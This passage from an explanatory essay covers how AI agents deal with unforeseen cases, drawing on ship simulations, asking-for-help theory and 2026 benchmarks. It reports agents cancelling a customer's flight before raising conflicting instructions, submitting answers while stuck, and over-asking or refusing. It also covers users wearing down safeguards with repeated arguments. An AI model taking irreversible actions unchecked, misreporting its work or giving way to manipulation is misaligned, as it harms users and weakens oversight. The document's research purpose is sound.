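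4. Propose several courses of action, evaluate them and choose one. If a copy is enough, the agent can archive the records and then delete the volume. If it can't find out, it can keep the volume and ask the company's lawyers.
5. Carry out the choice and monitor whether it resolves the conflict. The agent confirms that the archived copy opens before it deletes anything.

Jones and colleagues test parts of this with simulations of an autonomous ship. In one, a ship with urgent orders to return to port and limited fuel for a search discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard. A policy that weighs the value of a rescue against the value of returning seems to work well over 1,000 runs. But it sometimes heads back to port after spotting the sailor, which violates a widely held norm that rescue becomes a duty once someone is in sight. A policy that heads back only while nobody is in sight, or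 after the rescue, does nearly as well on both measures.

In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the autonomous ship can protect only one. Ranking its duties doesn't help, because it has the same duty to each ship. It does best by combining each ship's likely ransom with the chance of reaching that ship in time. Command then sends a memo saying that more merchant ships now carry water cannons. If the autonomous ship ignores the memo, it protects ships that could have defended themselves and leaves others exposed. The same claim in a random social media post would deserve less weight than a memo from command.

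A wider search can also remove the conflict. In a scenario that was not simulated, the ship has to choose between stopping pirates and inspecting an object adrift in a shipping lane. It sends an aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates, and comes back later to inspect the object.

These examples show that the extra information is valuable, but not that an agent could find it, because Jones and colleagues chose which facts were relevant. The researchers also didn't ask people what the ship should do. The first step is the weakest because it depends on recognising that a case is new, and a temporary volume that holds live data can look ordinary.

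### Asking for help

Benjamin Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an agent should ask for help when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and act cautiously until help arrives. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it can only find out from new information. Constant supervision could supply that information, but it would be too slow and require too many people.

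Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this approach can be guaranteed to work. At each step *t*, the agent receives an input *xₜ* and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Let μₜ be the chance of getting through that step without an irreparable error. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these chances, so small risks add up. An agent that is safe 99.9% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent's regret is how much worse it does than the mentor would have:

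R = Π μₜ(mentor) − Π μₜ(agent)

The first result is that if the agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, then on some problems it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even though the mentor never would.

The second result gives conditions under which both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is irreparable. The problem must also allow "local generalisation", meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for some constant C

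|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ C × distance(x, x′)

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. Before it follows a candidate, it looks for a similar past input on which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. For inputs with *n* dimensions and two possible actions, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four trillion times as many steps. This is an upper bound, so the algorithm might do much better in practice. Plaut doesn't intend the algorithm for practical use and acknowledges that it assumes the agent can measure similarity perfectly.

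Hidden properties are a further problem because the mentor in this model chooses using the same input as the agent. If live and disposable volumes look identical in that input, the mentor must treat them alike. The agent could then match the mentor, with zero regret, while both destroy customer data. An engineer who knows more about the volume than the agent does could prevent this, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

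A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents that must also do useful work in a world where some changes are permanent. No such guarantee is possible without a mentor or some other assumption, because if one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, an agent can learn which is which only by risking the failure.

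### Do language models ask at the right time?

One of Anthropic's models stopped without prompting when it recognised a real company's name, but tests from 2026 suggest that agents often fail to stop or ask when they should.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1% of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Models did worst when the evidence conflicted and best when they lacked a tool that the task required.

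Many of the failures came from models acting on the category after a warning had appeared. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had shown the model the problem. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. If they had checked first, the customer would still have had a seat.

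The deletion calculation implies that an agent should be more careful when a mistake would do more damage. The models correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information, so they don't seem to have taken extra care with changes. This evidence is indirect because the comparison doesn't separate permanent changes from easily reversed ones.

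*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information they can't find themselves. The benchmark removes or obscures three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gives the agents a simulated colleague who supplies a fact if asked about it. With all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks. When it had to ask for the missing ones, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models tested. It asked about 61% of the missing facts, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the missing facts.

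Models didn't always ask about a gap they had noticed. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the model wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on incomplete workplace tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. By then, an agent may have done something it can't undo.

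HiL-Bench trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions by giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant one, and adding a final bonus based on the share of missing facts it uncovered. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, although each test used only 30 tasks.

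A prompt can help too. Plaut describes a 2025 experiment in which 12 models did 144 tasks with simulated tools. Telling the models they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not compare this with a prompt that only told the models to be careful, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit.

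Another approach is to have a separate program make the calculation. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small model to choose whether an agent should ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. It picks the option with the highest value of

chance of success − λ × cost − η × chance of a critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required permission. The developer sets the weights λ and η. To get outcomes missing from ordinary records, the researchers copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every available option from each. The program raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's overall score by up to 0.0575, a small gain. The researchers tried each option only once, so some of the outcomes used for learning were due to luck.

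### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, but approach unforeseen cases differently. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic writes that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and that following them rigidly can lead to bad results where they don't serve their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to give Claude good values and judgement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to judge well in new situations.

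Anthropic also lists the advantages of rules, many of which legal philosophers cite too. Rules are more predictable, violations are easier to spot, and a model that follows them is harder to manipulate. Anthropic thinks firm rules are most appropriate when errors would have very serious consequences, when a model's judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate it. Deleting storage volumes meets the first condition, so a fixed rule such as "never delete a volume without reading its log" would fit this approach.

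OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that it covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and default behaviour, and that OpenAI revises it when new cases need a rule. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the 2025 version as a five-level chain of command with specific rules attached.

A chain of command helps when two instructions conflict, because it determines which one takes priority. It helps less when a single valid instruction, such as "delete temporary volumes", covers a case its author didn't foresee. Revising the document fixes that kind of case for later models, but the first agent to meet it has to act without the revision. Anthropic's approach gives that agent more room to do the right thing, but also to rationalize doing the wrong one. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*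 quotes Anthropic's admission that its own document will probably be unclear or even contradictory in places.

### When caution goes wrong

An agent that asks about everything is of little use. HiL-Bench penalises this by combining the share of missing facts an agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that needed 50 questions to uncover four out of five facts would score only 14.5%. Too many questions can also make the answers worse. An engineer who gets 100 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, may start approving them without looking and miss more live volumes. The agent should therefore use automatic checks first and ask only about cases they can't settle.

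In response to worries about how many questions agents would ask, Plaut says that people should not deploy agents in high-stakes work if they can't supervise them at least partly. But he expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to deploy them without supervision anyway, which is one reason he also studies agents that can't ask questions.

A supervisor may make the same mistake as the agent. If the engineer also relies on the "temporary" tag, asking adds a loss of 2 without preventing the mistake. Plaut and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the mentor, and suggest avoiding applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists. The agent can reduce the problem by asking "Does any running program use this volume?" instead of "May I delete this temporary volume?", which the engineer might answer by relying on the tag. Asking the person who created the volume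 also helps, because they are more likely to know what is on it.

Holding back can also do harm. Suppose the company's storage is full, and a service will fail, with a loss of 50, unless the agent deletes a volume. If the volume has a 5% chance of being live, deleting it loses 45.25 on average, so deleting is now slightly better than keeping it. Checking is still the best option if there is time. The same choice can arise with much more at stake when a medical system might withhold a drug or a ship might abandon a search, so doing nothing when in doubt is safe only where inaction does little harm.

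Finally, users can invent reasons for an exception. If an agent accepts a false argument only 1% of the time, a user who tries 100 independent arguments has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One defence is to let an argument prompt the agent to check, but not to let it justify a dangerous action by itself. If a user insists that a permanent volume is disposable, the agent can read the log, which the user's arguments can't change.

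This defence works less well when the facts are hard to verify. A journalist who wants to evade a censor can't ask the censor to confirm that the rule is unjust. An agent that demands proof would turn away the journalist as well as liars. How often it should risk turning away honest people depends on how much harm the liars could do with its help.
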